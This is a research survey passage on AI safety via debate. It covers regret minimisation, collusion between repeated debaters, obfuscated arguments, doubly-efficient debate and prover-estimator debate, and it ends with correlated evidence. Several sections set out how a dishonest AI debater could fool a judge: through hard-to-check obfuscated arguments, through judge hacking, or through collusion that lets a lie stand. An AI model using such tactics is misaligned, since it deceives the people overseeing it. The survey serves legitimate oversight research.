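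Best-of-N also differs from reinforcement learning because it selects a response separately for each question and leaves the model unchanged. It therefore can't show whether a proposer would learn a trick that fools the judge on every question. The team argues that a protocol must at least succeed under best-of-N to be worth training on. As evidence that the test applies enough pressure, the team cites a change of more than 20 percentage points in the proposer's win rate and judge hacking that was already visible at best-of-10.

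### Playing many debates

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), a different group from the ColMAD team, study repeating the whole debate game in *AI safety by debate via regret minimization*, later retitled *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*. They repeat the game because luck can outweigh merit in a single debate, but the more knowledgeable and truthful player should win the majority over many debates.

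Repeating a debate and taking the majority verdict reduces the effect of the judge's random errors, but it makes a consistent bias more likely to decide the outcome. Suppose the judge sides with the truthful debater 60% of the time, independently in each debate. The truthful debater then wins the majority of 101 debates about 98% of the time. But if the judge sides with the truthful debater only 40% of the time, the liar wins the majority about 98% of the time. Repeating the debate therefore won't help if the judge has a blind spot on that particular question.

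Debaters can also learn from repeated games. Regret measures how well a player has learned by comparing what it earned with what it could have earned against the moves its opponent actually made. External regret is how much more the player would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout. Internal regret is how much more it would have earned by replacing one strategy with another every time it used the first.

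Suppose Alice has taken part in ten debates, relying on quotations in five and analogies in the other five. The table shows how many debates she would have won with each strategy against Bob's actual arguments.

| Strategy | Debates in which Alice used quotations | Debates in which Alice used analogies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Analogies | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Statistics | 4 | 1 | 5 |

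Alice won 3 + 4 = 7 debates. No single strategy would have won more than five, so she has no external regret. But she would have won eight if she had used statistics whenever she used quotations, so her internal regret is 1. In general, internal regret is the largest value, over all pairs of strategies i and k, of

Σₜ xₜ(i) · [u(k, bₜ) − u(i, bₜ)]

Here xₜ(i) is the probability that Alice uses strategy i in debate t, bₜ is Bob's strategy in that debate, and u is Alice's payoff.

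Low internal regret leads to a correlated equilibrium, which is broader than a Nash equilibrium because it allows the players' choices to depend on a shared signal. With traffic lights, for example, each driver sees only one light, but a driver who sees green can infer that the other has red, and neither gains by ignoring the signal. In a repeated debate, the record of past play serves as the signal. If someone picked a past debate at random and told each debater only which strategy it had used, neither could gain much by switching from that strategy to another whenever it came up, as long as both had low internal regret.

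External regret, the simpler measure, is enough for an ordinary zero-sum debate. If both debaters have low external regret, the mix of strategies each has used over time is close to a Nash equilibrium, and their average payoffs are close to the value of the game. Chen, Chen and colleagues study internal regret because they also want to cover games that aren't zero-sum, such as a conversation where two AI systems work together to persuade a third party.

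### A game with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies

Standard methods for minimising regret keep a score for every strategy. In debate, every possible text is a strategy, and Hazan (2023), in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, a talk on the same work, puts the number at perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰. No computer could store that many scores. The paper therefore models the AI system as an oracle that can find the best response to the opponent's past moves. However, earlier work had proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret with such an oracle alone.

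The solution is to add randomness. In the contract debate, Alice can misquote clause 4 or clause 9, and Bob can quote only one of them. If she always misquotes the clause Bob has quoted less often, he can predict her choice and catch her every time. If she adds a random number to each clause's tally of Bob's quotes before comparing the tallies, he can't be sure which clause she will choose when the tallies are close. When Bob has quoted one clause much less often than the other, the noise rarely changes her choice.

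With an oracle that adds this kind of noise, a known algorithm already achieves low external regret. Internal regret is harder, and the new algorithm works in three steps before each debate:

1. Ask the noisy oracle many times which replacement ("use k instead of i") would have helped most so far.
2. Average the recommended replacements.
3. Find a mix of strategies that this average leaves unchanged, and play it.

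In the third step, the recommended replacements cancel out. If some move probability from quotations to statistics, others move the same amount back, directly or through other strategies. Following the recommendations therefore wouldn't change the player's payoff, and the noisy oracle ensures that no fixed replacement would have done much better than following them. Each call to the oracle returns only two strategies, so the algorithm has to balance only the strategies the oracle has returned, not all 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

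After T debates with N possible strategies, total regret grows no faster than √(T ln N). With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, ln N is about 693. If a win is worth 1, the bound on regret per debate is 0.26 after 10,000 debates and 0.026 after a million, ignoring a constant factor.

For 10,000 debates and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 138,000 oracle calls before each debate. Hazan said that the algorithm was not yet practical but that the idea of adding randomness might be. The oracle is also a strong assumption, because finding the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arguments is much of what makes debate hard for a real model.

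Low internal regret is also not enough to guarantee a correlated equilibrium. Internal regret measures the gain from replacing one strategy with another, but in a correlated equilibrium a player must not be able to gain even by replacing all its strategies at once. With N strategies, that gain can be up to N times as large, which makes the guarantee useless when N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The first version of the paper stated the equilibrium result for all games. The later version avoids the factor of N only when a few strategies earn almost all the reward, which it compares to a debate in which only a few sentences are relevant.

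Chen, Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps in practice. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Only the debaters could see the passage. The researchers added noise to the scores that the judge reported to the debaters, made the debaters' wording more random, or did both. All three versions led to more correct verdicts than the control, but only the combination led to a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test). This is weak evidence, because the improvement would not be significant after correcting for testing three versions. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem, because the debaters didn't learn from one question to the next.

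The theory does not show that the resulting equilibrium is truthful. The theorem applies to any payoffs between 0 and 1, whatever the judge rewards. If the judge in the contract debate sides with the truth only 40% of the time, debaters with low regret would learn to give the false answer.

### When debaters could cooperate

Debaters who meet repeatedly might agree to go easy on each other instead of learning to win. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) describes an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated version in which both players always cooperate. One player uses "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The other uses "grim trigger", which cooperates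 until the opponent defects and then defects forever. If the number of repetitions is fixed in advance, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is to defect every time, because both players will defect in the last round, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

The folk theorem generalises the example. As *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) explains, a pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if some combination of outcomes of the single game produces it and each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee against a hostile opponent. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) finds such an equilibrium for a broad class of two-player games in time polynomial in the size of the game, but debate is an enormous game.

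In a zero-sum debate, only one outcome satisfies both conditions. Suppose Alice and Bob can each guarantee winning 50% of the time. Their win rates always add up to 100%, so neither can win more than 50% without pushing the other below what it can guarantee. If Alice deliberately loses today's debate and Bob deliberately loses tomorrow's, each still wins half the time. Irving and colleagues accordingly note that debaters who remember earlier debates do no better than debaters who treat each one as a separate game.

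Debaters who gain nothing from cooperating may still have no reason to refuse. Suppose again that the judge sides with the truth 80% of the time, and that Alice always lies and Bob always agrees. Each wins half the time. If Bob disputes a lie, he has an 80% chance of winning that debate, and Alice can't punish him afterwards, because he can always win half the time by telling the truth. So Bob gains by disputing if each debate counts. But if he cares only about his average over infinitely many debates, one extra win doesn't change it, so it is also an equilibrium for Alice to always lie and Bob to always agree.

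Both debaters can gain if they have a payoff besides winning the debate. For example, each might receive 10 extra points whenever the judge accepts the false answer, on a scale where one point equals one percentage point of win probability. Sornwanee's ε, when negative, is a shared interest of this kind.

| Alice's answer | Bob's reply | Alice's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Agrees | 50 | 50 |
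| True | Disputes | 82 | 22 |
| False | Agrees | 60 | 60 |
| False | Disputes | 22 | 82 |

In a single debate, Bob still disputes a lie, because disputing is worth 82 points to him and agreeing is worth 60, so Alice tells the truth. The shared interest would have to exceed 37.5 points before he let the lie stand. In repeated play, a shared interest of 10 points can be enough. Suppose Alice lies as long as Bob agrees, and tells the truth forever if he ever disputes. By disputing, Bob gains 22 points once and loses 10 in every later debate. Agreeing is better for him if each debate has at least a 69% chance of being followed by another.

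As in the prisoner's dilemma, this arrangement fails if both debaters know which debate is last. It also requires Bob to care about later debates. If training rewards him for each debate separately and gives him no memory of earlier ones, he has no reason to pass up the 22 points.

Requiring low regret also rules out this arrangement. The regret calculation holds Alice's past lies fixed and leaves out how she would have reacted if Bob had disputed them. Bob accumulates 22 points of regret per debate by agreeing each time, so a debater that minimises regret will start disputing. Leaving out the opponent's reactions makes regret a safer measure here, because collusion depends on the threat of retaliation, although this omission is the usual objection to using regret.

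The extra points don't have to come from a deliberate reward for fooling the judge. Demski's scoring rule, for example, gives both debaters a reason to stay silent. A trained model might also have aims of its own that the verdict doesn't affect. Holland, Zhu and Xue argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can pursue other aims by choosing which true arguments to make.

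## Can an honest debater with limited computing power still win?

Sampling more critiques or holding more debates helps the honest side only if it can find the flaw in a false argument. The PSPACE theorem assumes it always can, but a real debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument is wrong. A mathematician with a counterexample to a claimed theorem knows that a 300-page proof of it contains an error, but might need months to find the error. If the judge sides with Alice unless Bob can point to an error, she can win with this kind of obfuscated argument.

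### Debates between people about physics

Researchers at OpenAI encountered this problem in 2019 and 2020, when people played the debaters and the judge. Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

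The first debates, in free text, were unreliable even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Stricter rules made it harder for the dishonest debater to dodge questions, but ambiguity was still a problem. For example, a debater could argue that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill only if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, and that total doesn't change. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the honest one attacked by choosing the meaning that made it true.

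The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy has no information about which step will be attacked, so it can't adapt its answer. In debates between people, a teammate who has read the debate only up to that point can answer in place of the copy.

Cross-examination didn't help against obfuscated arguments. In one debate, about how far water squirts from two pipes, a researcher argued both sides. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

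As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell when they wrote *Debate update* (2020), a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying, and they had no way to prevent this. They based their conclusion on their own attempts, not on a measured failure rate. A reader asked whether other experts could spot the flaws and was told that the team hadn't tested this systematically.

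### How to build an argument that nobody can fault

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false as far as either debater knows, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together, the two claims imply F. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. Since F is false, the second claim is true only if A is false. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, and neither debater knows which.

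Alice can defend each claim in the same way. To support A, she picks another uncertain statement, B, and makes two claims: that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. She does the same for the second claim, which gives her four claims. Exactly one of the four is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

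The debater looks for a sub-claim that an honest opponent might also make, and that is probably true if the debater's answer is right but has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes this sub-claim is true and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed so many falsehoods that the wrong answer follows easily.

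Another example concerns RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime by running a quick test and proving that the test works. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably tell which without factoring RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would succeed. The honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring, so failure to find an error is evidence for the proof but not for the claims about factors. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart from honest ones.

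### One false claim in a hundred

Suppose Alice supports a false answer with 100 sub-claims. The answer follows only if all of them are true, and exactly one is false. Both debaters know that the answer is wrong, but neither knows which sub-claim is false. Bob can dispute one, and the judge always checks it correctly, but Bob has to guess which one to dispute, so Alice wins 99% of the time. If she told the truth and Bob agreed, she would win only 50% of the time, so she does better by lying.

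The judge also learns almost nothing from the debate. Suppose that half of all such arguments are sound and half contain one false sub-claim. After the disputed sub-claim passes the check, the judge's confidence in the answer should rise from 50% to 50.25%. Even with time to check ten sub-claims, the judge would find the false one only 10% of the time.

Harsher penalties for getting caught wouldn't help much if the judge sometimes makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true sub-claims, an honest Alice would lose 1% of her debates and a lying Alice about 2%.

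A judge who refused to trust long arguments would hurt honest debaters, who need them too. Barnes and Christiano listed about 30 sub-claims in one honest physics argument with less than half of it written out. At the points where the argument ended, the two sides' estimates never differed by more than about 4 percentage points (roughly 100% against 96%). The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. If 30 sub-claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 74% when each is 99% likely and 29% when each is 96% likely.

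The same problem can defeat Bob in the prime-counting debate. Suppose neither debater can count the primes exactly in a range of more than about 1,000 numbers, but both can estimate them well. Alice claims one prime too many among the first billion numbers and uses her estimates to divide the total plausibly between the two halves. Bob can't tell which half is wrong, so he has to guess about 20 times before the range is small enough to count. If the extra prime ends up in just one of the small ranges, his chance of reaching it is about one in a million. Barnes and colleagues describe a general pattern in which each random choice rules out catching half of the remaining errors.

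An honest debater could instead argue that the opponent's whole argument looks suspicious. One of the researchers replied that the reasons for suspicion may be hard to justify to a judge. For example, an expert who has solved many physics problems may simply feel that one approach to a question will get messy. Debate is better suited to knowledge from step-by-step reasoning than to knowledge from long experience, and much of what an AI model learns in training may be of the second kind.

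Barnes and Christiano conclude that, when debaters have limited computing power, we can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw in it if its conclusion were false. This holds when the argument is short, or when it would take many errors to make the conclusion false.

### Writing out the whole argument

A reader of *Debate update* proposed that each debater first write out its full argument in language the judge can understand, so that the opponent could quote any unsupported or contradictory passage. The reply was that this works only if the argument is short enough to write down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that a protocol of this kind can be "doubly efficient", meaning that the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less.

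In this model, human judgment is an oracle that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. Anyone can query it, but nobody can see how it reaches its answers. The task is a program, a list of instructions that determines which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. A debater queries the oracle by predicting what a person would say. Only the judge's queries take up human time, because a person has to answer them.

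The paper's example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The reviewer searches for studies, leaves out any with clear methodological flaws, and analyses the rest statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgment. If the search finds 2,000 studies and each requires five such judgments, a person checking the whole review would have to make 10,000.

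With a deterministic oracle, which always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol is much like the one for circuits of logic gates. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, including her prediction of each human judgment. The judge checks only the step that Bob disputes, so a person has to answer at most one question.

Bob finds an error by carrying out the plan himself and comparing his record with Alice's. The first step where the two records differ is Alice's mistake, because everything before it matches. The debate therefore reduces the human judgments needed from 10,000 to one, but Bob still has to predict all 10,000.

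Another version halves the computation repeatedly, as in the prime-counting debate, so Alice doesn't have to show the judge every step. She describes the state of the computation at the halfway point, and Bob says whether the error comes before or after it. He can always pick the right half by running the computation from the last agreed state. For a million-step computation, this takes him 500,000 steps the first time, 250,000 the second, and about a million in all.

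### What completeness and soundness guarantee

In these protocols, Alice always argues that the answer is "yes" and Bob that it is "no". Two conditions define success:

- **Completeness:** if the answer is yes, Alice has an honest strategy that makes the judge say yes with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if the answer is no, Bob has an honest strategy that keeps the probability of a yes at or below s, whatever Alice does.

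Here c must be above ½ and s below ½. The honest strategies must run in limited time and still work against an opponent with unlimited computing power. With a deterministic oracle, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins.

Each question defines a constant-sum game in which Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge says yes and Bob's is the probability that the judge says no. In any equilibrium, each debater gets at least the payoff it can guarantee. Alice therefore gets at least c when the answer is yes and at most s when it is no, so the debater defending the truth always has the higher payoff.

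Unlike the original proposal, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version would still run the debate after training, but without a human judge. The user would trust Alice's output unless Bob pointed out a flaw.

### When people disagree about the answer

Human judgments vary, so a second version of the protocol uses an oracle that returns yes with some probability. Alice now has to predict that probability. For example, she might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study.

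The plan can't continue without a definite answer, and neither debater should be able to choose it. Alice and Bob each provide a random number between 0 and 1, using copies of themselves that can't see the other's number. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. For example, 0.62 and 0.91 add up to 1.53, so the result is 0.53. This is below 0.75, so the debate continues as if a person had said that the study is flawed. The result is random as long as at least one number is, so neither debater can rig it alone.

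If Bob thinks one of Alice's probabilities is wrong, he can stop the debate there. The judge then asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her prediction. If Bob never objects, the final result of the plan decides the winner.

A dishonest Alice could make many small errors instead of one large one. Suppose a plan gives a yes only if all 1,000 of its questions get a yes, and each has a 99.99% chance of getting one. The plan then gives a yes 90% of the time. If Alice understates each probability by 0.1 percentage points, the predicted chance of a yes falls to 33%, which changes the likely answer from yes to no.

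The theorem therefore depends on a number K, which limits how sensitive the plan is to such errors. If no probability is off by more than δ, the chance of a final yes changes by less than K × δ. In this example, K has to be more than 570, while for a plan that asks one question and adopts the answer, K is about 1.

The number of human judgments grows with K². The protocol saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps, which rules out the plan with 1,000 questions. If K stays fixed as plans get longer, so does the number of human judgments, but that number could still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The constants in the proof could probably be much lower, but the theorem describes how the number of judgments grows and doesn't show that a real debate would need few of them.

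The honest side also no longer wins every time. The theorem guarantees it at least a 60% chance of winning, and the judge can raise that close to certainty by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

### How little can the judge read?

In their 2026 paper on the judge's reading time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better than the one for circuits, which they call cross-examination.

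Suppose the question is whether a file of a million bits contains an odd number of ones. Changing any one bit changes the answer. If the judge reads 19 bits, the verdict can depend on at most 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) different bits across all possible debates, so some bits would never affect it. Changing one of those bits would change the correct answer but not the game or its winner. The judge therefore has to read at least 20 bits. Cross-examination uses 23, because a circuit with just under a million gates can answer the question.

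Choosing at random what to read doesn't help the judge much. A judge who may be wrong a third of the time still needs to read at least 17 bits for this file. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that finding a much harder case would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. If a problem in NP with n input bits required the judge to read log₂ n + 6 bits, any circuit that solved it would need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound they cite for an explicit problem is about 5n gates.

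Debaters may have to do a lot of computation even when the judge reads very little. To debate a circuit honestly, Alice and Bob only have to evaluate it, but the corresponding result for all of PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters' computing power were limited.

### Which problems does this cover?

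Doubly-efficient debate covers any problem that a program can solve in polynomial time using human judgments. It also covers problems whose solutions people could check if they had time to make every judgment. In the caffeine example, the researcher might ask only whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice would then have to propose a plan, justify its steps and carry them out, and Bob could dispute any of this.

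For problems of the second kind, the theorem assumes that an honest Alice already has a solution, but doesn't show that she can find one. If she can't, Bob wins even if a solution exists, so his win shows only that her proposal failed.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately and that the oracle is right. If most people would overlook a flaw in a study, the protocol treats the study as sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle gives some wrong answers.

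The most restrictive requirement is that the debaters must be able to produce the whole argument in steps a person could judge. Suppose a claim rests on ten sub-claims, each rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The lowest level then has a million claims. As Li and colleagues point out, doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgment here, but the debaters still have to work through the whole tree of claims, which is infeasible in most cases.

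An AI system might know the answer without being able to do this. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), an essay about the same research, considers a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. Suppose the model needs 1,000 steps to reach an answer, and a person could check each step only if the model broke it down into 1,000 smaller ones. The full argument would then have a million steps. Alice could try to shorten it by writing out her original 1,000 steps and expanding only the one that Bob disputes, which would take 2,000 steps in total.

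This makes obfuscated arguments possible again, because Alice can include steps that neither debater can evaluate. For example, she can claim that a product of two huge primes is itself prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no prime factor. At most two of these claims are false, but Bob doesn't know which, so he has to guess.

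The essay suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. He could secretly choose two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. Since he knows the factors, he can expose a false answer. This works only if Bob can create questions whose answers he knows and that the copy can't distinguish from real ones. This is easy for factoring, but for a problem based on cryptographic hash functions, which are designed to be difficult to reverse, it is hard to find even one question together with its answer.

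The copy could also say that it doesn't know. This would count against Alice only if Bob's question was about as hard as the one in the debate, and according to a reply under the essay, nobody knew how to formalise that comparison usefully. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different approach, prover-estimator debate, which expands only part of the argument but requires that small errors not change the conclusion.

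## Which protocols make honesty the best strategy for limited debaters?

Doubly-efficient debate protects the honest side by making Alice write out her whole argument, which may run to a million steps. Two later protocols follow only one branch of the argument and still aim to make honesty the best strategy. Both work only for arguments whose conclusions still hold despite small errors in the sub-claims.

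### Estimating instead of searching

An obfuscated argument beats Bob because he has to find the false sub-claim. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to find the mistakes in his estimates. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, call Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that her answer is right.
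2. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of each sub-claim. His estimates may depend on whether earlier sub-claims are true.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. That sub-claim becomes the current claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of levels. The judge then decides whether the last claim is true.

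Alice starts with a small reward, equal to the probability Bob assigned to her answer. At each level, the judge compares Bob's estimate for the current claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its sub-claims. Alice gains the difference if she predicted its direction correctly and loses it if she didn't. At the end, the judge's verdict replaces the implied probability. The stakes grow from level to level, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

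Suppose Alice says that a bakery opened before 1900 and supports this with an advertisement, a tax record and a photograph. The claim holds if at least two of these are genuine, and all three are. The stakes are 1 at the start, 4 for the consistency check and 16 for the judge's verdict on one document.

| Bob's estimate for the claim | Bob's estimate for each document | Start | Consistency check | Judge's verdict | Alice's total |
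|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 29% | 0.2 | 0 | 11.4 | 11.6 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.4 |

Bob does best by giving honest estimates. If he understates the claim and keeps his other estimates consistent with that, the judge's verdict exposes him, and if he switches to the truth halfway, the consistency check does. The stakes grow during the debate so that he loses more by getting caught late than he saved earlier.

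### Why the honest argument has to be stable

Suppose instead that Alice's argument has 100 sub-claims, all of them true and all needed for the claim. Bob gives the claim a 37% chance and each sub-claim a 99% chance. These estimates are consistent, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Alice gets 0.37 at the start, nothing from the consistency check and 0.16 from the judge's verdict, for a total of 0.53. She would have got 1 if Bob had been honest, so this time he gains by lying. His estimate for the claim was too low by 63 percentage points, but his estimate for each sub-claim was too low by only one.

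Stability rules out such arguments by requiring that when Bob's estimates for the sub-claims are each off by less than some small amount ε, the estimate they imply for the claim is off by even less. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's illustration, 90% confidence in each sub-claim should give, say, 95% confidence in the claim. The bakery argument passes this test, since 90% confidence in each of the three documents makes the claim 97% likely. In the argument with 100 sub-claims, 90% confidence in each would make the claim almost certainly false.

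Steeper stakes can make up for some instability. If the stakes were 1, 10 and 100, Bob's lie about the 100 sub-claims would give Alice 1.37 points, more than she gets from an honest Bob. But the one point she can count on would then be a hundredth of the largest stake instead of a sixteenth, so it would be harder to distinguish from the noise of individual debates.

### Why a lying Alice gains nothing

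Suppose instead that Alice's claim is false, as is exactly one of her 100 sub-claims. Both debaters know from other evidence that the claim is false, but neither knows which sub-claim is. Bob gives the claim a 0% chance and each sub-claim a 99% chance, and his estimates are consistent with exactly one sub-claim being false. Alice gains nothing at the start or from the consistency check. If she then picks a sub-claim and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.16 points 99 times in 100 and loses 15.84 points the other time, so her average gain is zero. Saying "too high" does no better.

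Bob can hold Alice to zero without knowing the truth, as long as he has estimates that she can't tell apart from it. The proof constructs these estimates by first treating every combination of answers as equally likely, then repeatedly finding a pattern that Alice could exploit and shifting the estimates to remove it, until none remain. This takes few corrections, so Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice.

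However, each correction uses the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to build him. The UK AI Security Institute includes this among the open problems in its research agenda. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the exponential-time step as probably unavoidable, though this has been neither proved nor refuted. Training would have to find Bob some other way, but *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that the agents trained in that study settled into degenerate strategies.

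The bound on Bob's size also contains a factor of 4 for each sub-claim in a split, which comes to about a million for ten sub-claims and a trillion for twenty. Real arguments would have to split into only a handful of parts at a time.

### What the guarantee covers

Alice leads and Bob follows, so the guarantee concerns Stackelberg equilibria. If, on nearly all questions, Alice has a stable argument for the truth and can answer every sub-claim in it, then in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium she answers more than a 1 − 4ε fraction of the questions correctly. For ε = 0.01, that is more than 96%.

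Brown-Cohen and Irving say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without a stable argument, an honest Alice may fail to earn her reward, but a lying Alice still earns close to nothing. Developers could therefore see from Alice's low average payoff that training had failed.

This is a weak kind of safety. With stakes of 1, 4 and 16 and an argument that needs 1,000 true sub-claims, Bob can reduce an honest Alice's total payoff to about 0.08 by giving each sub-claim a 99.6% chance. That is barely more than a liar gets, which is about zero. As UK AISI points out, the theorems guarantee nothing on problems that have no perfect answer, where the debate "could output anything". Neither lying nor honesty is rewarded on such questions, and safety depends on somebody noticing the low payoff and not using the answers.

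The protocol also assumes that Bob knows what Alice knows. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that Alice shouldn't be able to hide a flaw if the debaters are similar models and Bob can see her context or her thoughts. A very different or much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Which questions have stable arguments?

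Barnes, who had described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, praised the technical work in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She thought the difficulty had always been rejecting obfuscated arguments without also rejecting large honest ones. She called the stability condition "pretty strong" because it excludes any proof that needs all its steps to be correct, and said the protocol doesn't solve the examples from her original post. Irving agreed with her main comment. His post with Brown-Cohen leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments.

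Barnes saw two ways in which debate might still work. First, honest debaters might usually be able to find a compact, stable argument, which would make obfuscation rare in practice. The honest debaters in her own physics debates might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. But she doubted that a compact, stable argument can always be found, and gave the example of a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing a translation. Second, a protocol might identify the arguments in which debaters would know where to look for a flaw. Those arguments could then count as evidence even if they are large and unstable.

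Jacob Pfau, also commenting, proposed a test in which the debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem, but the judge can't, and they debate whether that proof uses a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different, correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau found it unclear what would count as independent evidence here.

Many arguments also contain a step that everything else depends on. UK AISI's example is working out what a vague question means before gathering evidence. If Alice gets the meaning wrong, later evidence can't help. The theorems treat such steps as known to everyone, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

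Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence. The construction, which goes back to von Neumann, replaces each human judgment with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence, so a few wrong pieces can't change the result. It remains difficult to establish that the evidence is independent.

### When the evidence shares a source

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a note from August 2026, works out what happens when the evidence only looks independent. Its author doesn't work on debate protocols and had not had the argument checked by anyone who does. The author presents it as a formal version of a known open problem.

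Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of three pieces is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority of eleven is wrong 0.03% of the time. Suppose instead that all the pieces rely on one source, which is wrong 10% of the time. Each piece still has the same error rate, so checking them one at a time can't distinguish this case from the first. But the majority is now wrong 10% of the time, however many pieces Alice collects.

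This central argument is correct. The note's further claim, that such a shared blind spot is the worst case for any given correlation, is wrong. With eleven pieces, a random six could be wrong together 18.3% of the time, with all eleven right the rest of the time. Each piece would still be wrong 10% of the time, but the majority would be wrong almost twice as often as with the single source.

The note also derives a ceiling from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average. If each piece is wrong with probability p and the correlation between any two errors is c, the failure rate of a very large vote is at most

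c·p(1 − p) / [c·p(1 − p) + (½ − p)²]

For p = 10% and c = 0.01, this gives 0.56%, or about one vote in 180. According to a separate calculation in the note, no amount of evidence with a correlation of 0.01 is worth more than 100 independent votes. That comparison understates the harm from correlation, because 100 independent votes with this error rate would almost never produce a wrong result.

The theorem itself requires much better evidence. Each piece may be wrong with probability at most ε/4n, where n is the length of the question. With ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this limit is one in 400,000, so a single source behind the whole argument would rarely cause an error. But suppose an argument contains a million judgments, and the pieces of evidence for each judgment share a hidden source, different for each judgment. At that error rate, 2.5 judgments would be wrong on average, whereas with independent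 evidence almost certainly none would be.

An argument can be stable even if its evidence is correlated. When a common source fails, all the evidence supports the same false conclusion, and a unanimous vote is as stable as a vote can be. Alice can then earn her full reward with a stable argument for that conclusion. So although the protocol may not need stability for safety, it does need the pieces of evidence to be independent whenever stability comes from counting them.

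The note suggests estimating correlations from past debates and distrusting any vote whose ceiling is too high, but acknowledges that a patient adversary could first build up a clean record. Human judges are another shared source of error because their biases, according to UK AISI, are similar across people and over time. One commenter on the post imagined judges who rate every negative-sounding claim as improbable. Alice could steer the debate to such a claim, and Bob would have to contradict either the judge or his own earlier estimates. Irving replied that debate only speeds up an evaluation people could in principle do in full, so a bias in that evaluation can ruin the result before the protocol is applied.

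### Measuring how fragile an argument is

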